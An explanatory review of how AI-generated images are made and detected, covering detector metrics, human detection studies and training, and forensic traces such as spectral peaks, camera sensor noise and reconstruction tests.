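# Detecting AI-Generated Images: Methods, Benchmark Datasets and Limits

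## What is an AI-generated image, and what does detecting one involve?

An AI-generated image is a picture whose pixels all come from a generative model, a program that has learned from a large collection of existing images how to produce new ones. The user usually gives this program, or generator, a text prompt describing the picture they want. A real image is a photograph or any other picture that no generator made. A detector is a program meant to tell the two apart by scoring how likely each image is to have come from a generator.

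Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, observe that content moderators, forensic investigators and the operators of online platforms typically run published detectors as they are, because they lack the expertise, computing power or labelled images to retrain them. Whether a detector works for them depends a good deal on how the images they check were made.

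### How generators make images

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) covers half a dozen families of generator, roughly in the order they appeared. Detection research mostly concerns two of them, GANs and diffusion models.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both training images and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each came from the training data. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more. Every GAN is therefore trained with a detector of generated images, and its generator learns to get past that particular detector.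 Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this process has a single optimum, where the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a probability of one half. Real networks have limited capacity, so the proof does not guarantee that a real GAN's images are undetectable.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed random noise into training images at 1,000 strengths, from barely visible to nearly total, and trained a network to predict the added noise. To make a new picture, their program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of it and mixes in a little fresh noise. After 1,000 steps, the result is a clean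 picture that was never in the training data. Newer related methods, which Shirvani covers as flow matching, need fewer steps.

Running a large network repeatedly over every pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced it by running the diffusion model on compressed images. They first trained an encoder network that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and a second network, the latent decoder, that turns the grid back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The diffusion model then learns to produce these grids, with the text prompt guiding each step, and the latent decoder converts the finished grid into an image in a single pass.

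Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PiD* that most practical high-resolution generators now have a latent decoder, including autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The decoder matters for detection because the whole image passes through it, whatever the prompt was, and because enlarging a small grid into a full picture can leave regular traces. It also loses some fine detail. But a detector cannot rely on finding the marks of a standard decoder. Some diffusion models work on pixels directly, and Lu and colleagues' system replaces the usual decoder with a second diffusion model, which adds fine detail of its own while enlarging the picture four or eight times.

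### Generated images, AI-edited images and face swaps

A generator can also change part of an existing photograph, for instance by removing a person or replacing the background. Most of the resulting AI-edited image may still be what the camera recorded. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's and leaves the body and surroundings unchanged. People often use "deepfake" for all of these. Ren and colleagues use the word only for forged identity, chiefly face swaps, and exclude such images from their tests.

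The distinction matters because different kinds of fake image carry evidence in different places. *Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that the detectors for each kind rely on. A face swap may have a seam where the new face meets the old head, or facial features whose positions do not fit together. In a locally edited photograph (the paper puts edits by generators and by hand in one class), the fine noise of the camera sensor may break off at the edge of the altered region. A wholly generated image has no seam and no untouched region to compare with the rest. Detectors for such images rely on statistical patterns that run across the whole frame, which are of little use for detecting a photograph in which only the face is new.

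In *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), the GuangJian Team of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested how well a detector trained on one kind of forgery works on another. The team trained separate versions of one model, each on a single kind of forgery. The version trained only on generated images correctly classified 92.9% of the test images in that category, but only 28.3% of those in the facial forgery category. The version trained only on facial forgeries correctly classified 88.7% of the test images in its own category and 45.8% of those in the generated image category. These failures seem avoidable, since the full model, trained on 12.5 million images of every kind, including forged documents, reached 96.4% on generated images and 89.5% on facial forgeries. Most detectors in use have not been trained on such a broad range of images.

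Another approach is to run several specialised tools and weigh their results. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (2026) describes such a system applied to one face-swapped picture. Two face-forgery detectors classified the picture as forged with high confidence. A detector of wholly generated images returned only a weak signal, close to its threshold. Two tools for finding local edits gave scores at the very top of their scale, but the system discarded their results because their maps of the altered area covered the full face or made no spatial sense. The system relied on the right detectors here, but a single case can't show how often it would.

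The different categories also increasingly come from the same generators. *Venus-DeFakerOne* cites generators such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which can create a picture from a prompt or edit one that the user supplies, so one program may produce an invented street scene, an altered invoice and a changed face. Someone checking a suspect picture rarely knows in advance which of these it is. Even if a detector of generated images classifies it as real, it may still be a face swap.

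### From a picture to a verdict

There are three ways to find out whether a generator made an image. A person can look at it, a detector can analyse its pixels, or software can read a mark that the maker left, which is either an invisible watermark in the pixels or a signed record attached to the file. Looking and pixel analysis need only the image, but both can be wrong. A mark can give stronger evidence, provided that the maker left one and it is still there.

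The second way produces a number, which detectors calculate by different methods. The detector in *Venus-DeFakerOne* is a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. The question might be "Are there any signs of tampering in this image?" The program uses only the probabilities the model gives to eight possible first words of the answer, four affirmative (Yes, Yeah, True, Sure) and four negative (No, Not, Never, None). It rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and the score is the total for the affirmative words.

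To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector calls an image generated. *Venus-DeFakerOne* uses 0.5, and so do Ren and colleagues for every detector they test. But 0.5 may not be the threshold that best separates generated images from real ones for a given detector, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten images with that score are generated.

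### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector scores six images, three generated and three real.

| Image | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.9 | generated | yes |
| Real | 0.7 | generated | no |
| Generated | 0.6 | generated | yes |
| Generated | 0.4 | real | no |
| Real | 0.3 | real | yes |
| Real | 0.1 | real | yes |

Recall is the share of generated images that the detector flags. Here it flags two of the three, so recall is 2/3. The false positive rate is the share of real images that it flags, which is one of three here. Accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly, which is four of six.

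All three figures depend on the threshold. At 0.8 the detector flags only the highest-scoring image, so recall falls to 1/3 and the false positive rate to zero. At 0.35 it catches all three generated images and still wrongly flags only one real image, so 0.35 is a better threshold than 0.5 for these six images. A user would need a set of images of known origin to find this out.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones, without depending on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the three generated and three real images form nine pairs. The generated image at 0.9 outscores all three real ones, while those at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore the real images at 0.3 and 0.1 but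 not the one at 0.7. The generated image therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 7/9, or about 0.78. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, and the area under it is also 7/9.

Accuracy measured on generated images alone is recall, the share of those images that a detector correctly labels as generated. Published figures of this kind are often below the 50% that random guessing would get, but that does not make the detectors worse than guessing. Averaged over the detectors that Ren and colleagues ran, for example, recall was 18% on images from Adobe's Firefly v4, 21% on Flux Dev and 24% on Midjourney v7. A program that called every image generated would score 100% on this measure, yet it could not tell generated images from real ones.

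The six images show how a respectable detector can have low recall. With the threshold at 0.8, it detects only 33% of the generated images. Yet it classifies every real image correctly, its accuracy over all six is 67%, and its AUC is still 0.78, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. Low recall means that a detector misses most generated images, which is a serious failing for anyone relying on it. But judging whether its scores carry any information also requires its results on real images. Ren and colleagues found several cases in which a detector had an AUC above 0.8 on a dataset but an accuracy below 50%, which they attributed to badly placed thresholds. Such a detector may only need a new threshold, but choosing one takes labelled images of the relevant kind, which most users do not have.

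The mix of images in a test can also lower accuracy. A detector that flags one forgery in ten and also one real image in ten is no better than guessing. It is right half the time on equal numbers of each, but only 26% of the time if four fifths of the test images are forgeries. A similar imbalance is the most likely explanation for the 28.3% in *Venus-DeFakerOne*, where a model trained on generated images was tested on forged faces. Du and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same Ant Group team, ran a similar experiment with a different model on the same image collection and reported AUC. When trained only on generated images, their detector scored 0.96 on generated images, 0.55 on facial forgeries and 0.42 on local edits. The 0.55 means that it could hardly tell forged faces from real ones, not that it systematically mistook one for the other. Training on local edits worked much better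 for facial forgeries, with an AUC of 0.81, perhaps because a face swap is itself a kind of local edit, but that detector scored only 0.59 on wholly generated images.

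## How well can people tell generated images from photographs?

People could usually recognise images from early text-to-image generators, but with current ones they do little better than guessing. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Das reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, about 71% of the time. For generators released since 2025, the figure was about 54%. Taken literally, both figures are recall, the share of generated images that people correctly identified. Das calls 54% close to chance, which is true only if the same people also labelled about half of the real images as generated. If they had mislabelled only one photograph in ten, 54% would be well above chance.

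Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz provides more complete evidence because it has results for both generated images and photographs. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people around the world and found that 62% were correct. According to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), players correctly identified about 63% of the generated images. If half the images in the quiz were real, players also correctly identified about 61% of the real ones and mistook the other 39% for generated images, which is the false positive rate.

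At the quiz's rates, viewers would be unreliable at picking out generated images in any collection that is mostly real. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 images are generated. A viewer would flag 63 of those and 351 of the 900 real images, so only about 15% of the flagged images would be generated.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a result closer to Das's. His website showed each visitor 20 images from a pool of 120. The pool combined real pictures from a large public collection of web images with counterparts he made with Midjourney. Over 233 sessions, 165 users were right 54% of the time, and those who tried again improved little.

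### Why the figures differ

People did much better in the largest of these experiments. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people on 450 generated and 149 real images. People were right 83% of the time, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*. Averaging this figure with the other results of 62% and 54% would be a mistake, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect the score.

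One possible reason for the gap is the choice of images. Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases, and a different 120 images from the same generator might have given a much higher figure. But Kamali and colleagues also selected theirs, making more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion and keeping those they judged not immediately identifiable as generated. Their participants still did well, so selection can't explain the whole gap. Selection also doesn't make a test unrealistic, because someone who wants to deceive people will pick the best of many attempts too. Kamali and colleagues found that this human selection had a significant effect on accuracy, and concluded that the generators of 2024 could not yet produce large numbers of convincing fakes automatically.

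The share of real images also affects scores. Three quarters of the images in Kamali and colleagues' collection were generated. In a test with that proportion, a participant who calls every image generated would score 75%, compared with 50% in a test with equal numbers of real and generated images.

Viewing time also significantly affected accuracy when Kamali and colleagues showed images for one, five, ten or twenty seconds, or without a limit, choosing the duration at random. Pavão's users took an average of 7.3 seconds per image. Someone scrolling through a social media feed probably gives most pictures less time than that.

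The age of the generator explains part of the gap, since Kamali and colleagues tested generators from 2024 and Das's lowest figure is for those released since 2025. But in Microsoft's quiz, the images that fooled people most came from GANs, the oldest technology in the test. PetaPixel reports that players got 55% of these wrong. Roca and colleagues think that the look of an image depends on the generator's training data, not its architecture. If so, a GAN trained on ordinary snapshots could well be more deceptive than a later diffusion model trained on polished, dramatic pictures.

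Some tests are easier because they show people a real and a generated image side by side and have them pick the generated one, so they only need to decide which looks more suspicious. The share of pairs they get right is the human equivalent of AUC, and it can be well above their accuracy on single images. Joe Youngblood's *Study*, a marketing consultant's survey of 4,016 Americans, used such pairs. About 80% of respondents picked out the generated picture of a SpaceX Starship launch. However, all the generators his team tried seemed to get the rocket wrong, so the result may be due more to the subject than to people's ability to spot generated images.

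### Which scenes and flaws give images away

Players of Microsoft's quiz were most accurate on portraits of people and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Roca and colleagues attribute this to an innate human ability to recognise faces. Viewers also have less to check in a landscape, since they don't know, for example, how many branches a particular tree should have.

Kamali and colleagues used only pictures of people and sorted them by complexity: close-up portraits, full-length pictures of one person, posed groups and candid groups. They found that complexity significantly affected how accurately people judged an image. A portrait against a blurred background contains little besides one face, while a candid group has many hands, overlapping bodies and objects in use, any of which a generator can get wrong. This is compatible with the Microsoft result, which compares portraits with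 scenery rather than with crowds.

The same researchers sorted the visible flaws, or artifacts, in diffusion-generated pictures of people into five classes. They drew up an initial list from academic papers, news guides and online forums, then revised it based on their participants' accuracy and comments.

| Class of flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical implausibility | A body departs from realistic or common forms | Extra fingers, misaligned eyes |
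| Stylistic artifact | The picture has a look that is typical of generators | Shiny or plastic skin |
| Functional implausibility | An object could not work as intended | A bicycle whose pedals connect to nothing |
| Violation of physics | The scene breaks physical laws | A shadow that does not match its object |
| Sociocultural implausibility | People appear in a way that their culture's norms make unlikely | A wedding party dressed for the beach at a state funeral |

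Visible flaws help people recognize a generated image only if they look for them. In March 2023, generated pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump under arrest spread widely on social media, even though, as Kamali and colleagues point out, the pictures contained distorted hands and faces, implausibly held objects and mismatched shadows.

Generators have since removed many of the best-known signs. An expert interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* in July 2026 said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. The programme's reporter scored three out of 12 on a quiz before learning what to look for. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports that warped backgrounds have also become a much less reliable cue. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according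 to science* reports the same of the uncanny sheen and impossibly smooth skin of older generated faces.

These are impressions rather than counts, and they mostly concern anatomy and surface style. They are weaker evidence about shadows, machinery or social setting, where a generator has to get the relations between things right as well as each thing's appearance. Generators still make errors. *Can you spot all the clues* (Foley, 2026) gave readers of the design magazine Creative Bloq a puzzle in September 2026 using a generated "photo" with many more errors than a first glance suggested. But a forger, unlike a puzzle-setter, would choose a picture without errors. Five fingers on each hand are therefore hardly evidence that an image is real, although a sixth finger is still good evidence that it is generated.

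### Can training help?

Most attempts to train people have taught them to look for flaws. In an earlier experiment with GAN faces, participants performed close to chance. Showing examples of typical artifacts and giving feedback after every answer raised accuracy to only 59%.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tried the same approach with both ordinary participants and super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. It cites earlier findings that people judge GAN faces to be more realistic than real ones. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* gives the results for 664 people. Without training, ordinary participants spotted 31% of the generated faces and super-recognisers 41%. Among separate participants who first saw examples of misaligned teeth, unusual hairlines and mismatched earrings,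 the figures were 51% and 64%.

An increase of about 20 percentage points is large for a brief lesson. But these figures measure recall, which people can raise simply by labelling more faces as generated.

In a 2024 experiment, training improved the accuracy of 32 US government intelligence analysts mainly on real images. An expert spent 30 minutes showing them patterns in 50 generated and seven real images. The analysts judged a varied set of pictures before and after the session, making 2,544 judgements in all. Their overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, and their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. If half the images were real, the gain on generated ones was about 4 points.

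So the analysts mostly learned to mistake fewer real photographs for generated ones, which is very useful to anyone who checks material that is largely real. The size of the effect is very uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 15.4 points for the overall gain and from 0.7 to 27.7 for real images.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) used six overall impressions of a face instead of flaws and got a much larger effect. People rate generated faces as more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and as less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Yildirim's explanation is that a generator trained on tens of thousands of faces produces something near their mathematical average, which looks typical.

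Untrained viewers' ratings reflect this difference, but the viewers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dawel says in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that "without training we often think these are markers of being human." The training therefore had to reverse an existing habit. In each of six blocks of 96 trials, the 45 participants saw faces, learned whether each was real or generated, and rated them on qualities such as symmetry or attractiveness. The researchers did not tell them how the six qualities related to whether a face was real, but participants could work this out over the course of the trials.

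When the researchers then tested the participants on new faces, everyone had improved, average accuracy had nearly doubled, and the best scores were almost perfect. Results from a control group that took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation. The team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the training with new participants. MacLaurin reports a gain of "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. This probably means percentage points, because the Canadian researchers say their participants improved just as much as the Australian ones.

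The meaning of "nearly doubled" depends on the test. When people choose between real and generated, guessing scores 50%, so doubling that would require a perfect score. The researchers' account for Child Magazines, an Australian publisher for parents, describes a test with three faces, exactly one of them generated. Participants picked the generated face 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, where guessing would give 33%. That is a big improvement, but the format helped participants. Someone looking at a single profile picture has no real faces beside it for comparison and doesn't know how many fakes to expect.

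All the generated faces came from StyleGAN, a family of GANs dating from 2019. Dawel calls them some of the most convincing fakes available, which fits the GAN result in Microsoft's quiz. Dawel says the team still has to find out whether the training carries over to other generated faces. It may not carry over fully, because StyleGAN takes no text prompt, whereas users of modern generators can ask for a crooked nose or a lopsided grin. Scientific American notes that a different prompt can make visible glitches disappear, and the same may be true of excessive symmetry. The six qualities don't help with pictures that lack a prominent face, such as a flooded street or a damaged building. It is also unknown how long the benefit of training lasts.

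### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence in telling generated images from photographs has not fallen along with their accuracy. *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, by the survey company Conjointly, reports that the share of US adults who felt confident or extremely confident rose from 31% in June 2023 to 42% in October 2024, while the share who correctly identified at least 70% of the images fell. None of the 310 respondents in 2024 got every image right. In September 2025, Conjointly tested 301 US adults on six real images and six from a newer Google generator. Accuracy was still low, and 42% still felt confident, according to *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* found that 57% of 1,509 US adults were at least somewhat confident in 2025, but its question covered text and video as well as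 images.

Familiarity with older fakes may be part of the reason. Researchers at the University of New South Wales and the Australian National University blame outdated visual cues, according to Gilbert's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). Someone who learned to look for mangled hands in 2023 has probably caught several fakes that way, but never finds out about the ones they missed. In the researchers' experiment, realistic AI faces fooled even people with exceptional skills, and the 125 participants included 36 super-recognisers (Australian National University, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026). Misplaced confidence can also lead people to reject a genuine photograph.

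Dawel and colleagues found that their training also brought participants' confidence into line with their accuracy. Participants were surer of their correct answers than of their mistakes only after the training. An untrained viewer's certainty that a face is real or generated is therefore weak evidence.

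## What traces do image generators leave?

Generators now make fewer of the errors that people look for, so most detectors rely on traces too faint to see. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) argue that any method of making images leaves such traces, because the processing produces them whatever the picture shows. Most traces in generated images arise because a neural network enlarged the image from something smaller and no camera sensor recorded it.

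### Copies left by enlarging

Generators typically start from a small grid of numbers and double its width and height several times to produce a full-size picture, a process called upsampling. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, showed that the two most common upsampling methods work in the same way. Both insert a row of zeros after every row and a column of zeros after every column, which causes the trace, and then a filter replaces each zero with a mixture of its neighbours.

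Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 4, 2, 0, 2. A Fourier transform rewrites the row as a sum of waves, and the strengths of those waves form its spectrum, which here is 8, 4, 0, 4. The 8 is the total of the values. The first 4 is the strength of a wave that repeats once across the row, the 0 is the strength of a wave that repeats twice, and the last 4 mirrors the first. Inserting a zero after each value gives 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, and the spectrum becomes 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4, which is the original spectrum repeated. A wave that repeats four times across the row now has a strength of 8, although the original row contained no detail that fine.

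Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens for rows of any length. Each number in a spectrum is a sum of the pixel values, weighted by the height of a wave at each pixel. In the example, a wave that repeats once and a wave that repeats five times have the same height at every original pixel. They differ only at the inserted pixels, which add nothing to the sum because their values are zero.

The filter then has to remove the copy. The table shows how well three simple filters do this for the same row, comparing the wave that repeats once, which belongs to the picture, with the wave that repeats three times, which comes from the zeros.

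| Filter | Enlarged row | Original wave | Copy | Copy relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Repeat each value | 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 41% |
| Average the neighbours | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Wider smoothing | 3.5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 3% |

The widest filter nearly removes the copy, but it also flattens the row, lowering its highest value from 4 to 3.5. In a picture, that loss of contrast is blur, and Zhang and colleagues point out that blurry images are also easy to recognise. Many generators also learn their filters during training, and these filters are not guaranteed to suppress fine waves.

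Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, found the effect in real GANs. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each source. In photographs of faces, the strength decreased smoothly towards finer detail, while faces from StyleGAN had a grid of bright spots across the spectrum. Several GANs trained on pictures of dogs left similar grids. To find the cause, the researchers trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling filter. Smoother filters produced weaker grids, which is good evidence that upsampling was responsible.

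### Spectral peaks in newer generators

Diffusion models also leave such spots, or peaks. To reveal them, Corvi and colleagues removed the noise from each image with a filter and subtracted the cleaned version from the original, leaving a noise residual that contains little of the scene. They averaged the residuals of 1,000 images per generator and computed the spectrum of the result. In 2022, they found clear peaks for GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion, but much weaker ones for two other diffusion models, ADM and DALL-E 2.

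A year later, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, linked the peaks to the latent decoder. They compared three slightly different latent diffusion models. Two had decoders that enlarge the compressed grid fourfold, and their peaks lay at multiples of 1/4 of the sampling frequency. The third model's decoder enlarges it eightfold, and the peaks lay at multiples of 1/8.

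More recent generators still leave peaks. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) examined uncompressed images from eight generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Their detector only averages the spectrum at the points of a regular grid, and they set its threshold to give 5% false positives on a separate set of real images. It flagged every image from Flux 1.1 Pro and Midjourney, but only 54% of those from SDXL, an older version of Stable Diffusion, and 30% of those from Starry AI. Newer decoders may leave different patterns, especially if they are diffusion models, like the one Lu and colleagues built.

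Mandelli and colleagues then erased the peaks and ran the detectors again. As expected, the simple detector lost most of its recall. Only one of the five neural-network detectors that had done well on the original images lost about half its recall. The best, which had flagged 99.8% of the images, hardly changed. So the peaks are real and measurable, but most of these detectors must have learned to use something else.

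One possible trace is the overall shape of an image's frequency spectrum. In photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so detail twice as fine has about a quarter of the power. In a 2023 study, Corvi and colleagues compared generated images with the photographs used to train each generator and found that most generators departed from this curve, often with too little detail at intermediate frequencies. But the photographs in one well-known collection of faces had already been resized, which smooths an image, and their spectra looked much like those of some generated faces, so a detector that relies on this trace could produce false positives.

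Ordinary file handling easily hides the peaks. JPEG compression processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a pattern with the same spacing as the one from an eightfold decoder. In the 2023 tests, strong compression completely hid the traces of Stable Diffusion. A generator can also learn the JPEG pattern. Two diffusion models trained on compressed pictures of bedrooms reproduced it in new, uncompressed images.

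A detector that relies on spectral traces can fail when images are processed or come from a different generator. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues trained Zhang and colleagues' spectrum-based detector on images from ProGAN, an early high-resolution GAN, and tested it. Its AUC was 0.992 on uncompressed ProGAN images, but 0.485, no better than guessing, after cropping, resizing to 200 by 200 pixels and JPEG compression. On uncompressed StyleGAN3 images, its AUC was 0.044, so generated images almost always scored lower than real ones. StyleGAN3's designers had tried to suppress the spectral copies, and the detector may have mistaken JPEG patterns in the real photographs for signs of generation.

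Developers can also train a generator to hide the trace. Shirvani describes a method that adds a penalty to the training objective when the spectrum of the generated images differs from that of real ones.

Peaks are also limited as evidence because they show only that a decoder processed the image. Mandelli and colleagues passed real photographs through a generator's encoder and decoder without generating anything new. The pictures looked almost the same but had acquired peaks. Detectors often classify such "laundered" photographs as generated, so someone could make a genuine picture look fake.

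### Camera noise and the sensor pattern

Cameras also leave traces in their images. Some elements of a camera's sensor respond to light slightly more strongly than others because of small manufacturing imperfections. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) explains that these differences form a pattern that is stable over time and present in every picture from that camera. This pattern is called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). *PRNU-Bench* (2025) describes it as multiplicative, meaning it grows with the light. An element that is 1% too sensitive would record 101 instead of 100 in a dark area and 202 instead of 200 in a brighter one.

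To measure the pattern, an analyst averages the noise residuals of many photographs from the camera. Random noise differs from shot to shot, so averaging reduces it by a factor of the square root of the number of images, or to a tenth for 100 photographs, while the fixed pattern remains. The analyst then correlates this pattern with the residual of the suspect image. If the correlation is high, that camera probably took the picture.

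A fully generated image should not match any camera, but it may match a generator. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) applied the same procedure to two GANs. As the number of averaged residuals rose from 2 to 512, a stable, nearly periodic pattern emerged for each GAN. Comparing an image with both patterns can indicate which GAN made it.

The sensor pattern is much better at confirming that a photograph is real than at proving that an image is generated. A fact-checker can conclude little from a missing match without reference photographs from the right camera, and these are rarely available for an anonymous post. Even a photograph from the right camera may fail to match if different software processed it. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) reports that processing the same images with different software reduced the correlation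 between the resulting camera patterns by 62% on average.

AI editing can also remove the camera's sensor noise pattern from parts of a photograph that the user did not mean to change. The usual method passes the whole picture through a latent decoder, which weakens fine sensor noise everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that this destroyed the match with the camera. Copying the original pixels back into the unedited background restored the match exactly in that area, and classical forensic methods then missed the edit.

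Detectors can also look for traces that cameras have in common, which requires no reference photographs. Most sensors record one of three colours at each point, and the camera calculates the other two from neighbouring points, which creates regular relations between pixels. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a network on photographs alone to learn such regularities. The network had to predict 14 items of camera metadata, including the model, aperture and exposure time, from the fine residuals of small patches. The patches came without their positions, so the network could make little use of what the picture showed. A statistical model of the network's measurements then flags any image whose measurements would be unlikely for a photograph.

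This approach has the advantage of needing no examples from any generator, but it depends on cameras continuing to record images in much the same way, and cameras are changing. Masud and Punnappurath (2026), in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, point out that when a picture is taken, neural networks inside the camera can now add detail that the sensor did not record. Usually this only sharpens edges or texture, but AI-based zoom and low-light enhancement can change what the picture appears to show, even though it is still a photograph in the ordinary sense.

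### Relations between neighbouring pixels

Upsampling also leaves traces that are visible without a Fourier transform. In the row 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 from the table above, the two values in each pair are identical. A generator's later layers blur this pattern but only partly remove it. *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2023) uses it in a method called neighbouring pixel relationships (NPR). NPR divides an image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and takes the differences between pixels within each block. This removes much of the scene, and a classifier learns from what is left.

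NPR performed poorly in later testing. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the published version on 11 benchmarks, after compressing the generated images in four of them so that file format would not reveal which images were generated. NPR's mean balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on real and on generated images, was 43.6%. One benchmark contains only generated images, and NPR flagged 3.4% of them. Without that benchmark, the mean is about 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

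That result counts more against this detector than against using fine pixel relations. In *Beyond Semantic Features*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) scrambled the brightness values of images before training a detector on them. Their formula turns the neighbouring values 100, 101 and 102 into about 0.2, 1.2 and −0.4, so smooth areas become rough and the content is harder to recognise. Their detector, trained on images from a single GAN and tested on images from nine, was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than NPR.

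In another version, each image got its own random table of replacement values, and the detector did about equally well. A random table destroys nearly everything about two neighbouring pixels except whether their values were the same. Much of the evidence must therefore lie in where neighbours are equal and where they differ. This also suggests why such evidence is fragile, since compression that changes a pixel by one brightness level can make equal neighbours unequal.

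*PatchCraft* (2023) compares the relations between pixels in richly textured patches, such as grass or hair, with those in plain patches from the same image. Rich texture has a more complicated distribution and is harder for a generator to reproduce, so the contrast between the two kinds of patch is different in a generated image than in a photograph. An image with little texture, such as a foggy landscape, presumably gives this method less evidence.

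In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) use a lossless image compression program instead of choosing a particular relation in advance. The program learns from real images to estimate how probable each pixel value is, given the surrounding pixels and a smaller version of the picture. They use these estimates to measure how surprising a new image is. Like the method of Zhong and colleagues, this requires no generated images for training.

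### Reconstruction tests

Another way to test an image is to see how well a generator can reproduce it. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024) explains that a diffusion model can accurately reconstruct images that came from a diffusion model, but not real ones. The reconstruction error can therefore serve as a detection score.

A toy decoder shows why this might work. Suppose it can only produce rows of pixels in which each value appears twice, and its encoder replaces each pair with its average. A row made by the decoder, such as 4, 4, 2, 2, is encoded as 4, 2 and decoded without error. A photograph with the values 5, 3, 1, 3 is also encoded as 4, 2, but it comes back as 4, 4, 2, 2, so every pixel is off by 1. The decoder cannot restore the differences within each pair because averaging removes them, and its own images never contain such differences.

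DIRE (Zhendong Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a whole diffusion model. It runs the model in reverse to turn the image step by step into something close to pure noise, runs it forwards to generate an image from that noise, and subtracts the result from the original. A classifier trained on these differences then classifies the image as real or generated. AEROBLADE (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) skips the diffusion steps. It passes the image through the encoder and latent decoder once and measures how much the image changes, so it needs no training and much less computation.

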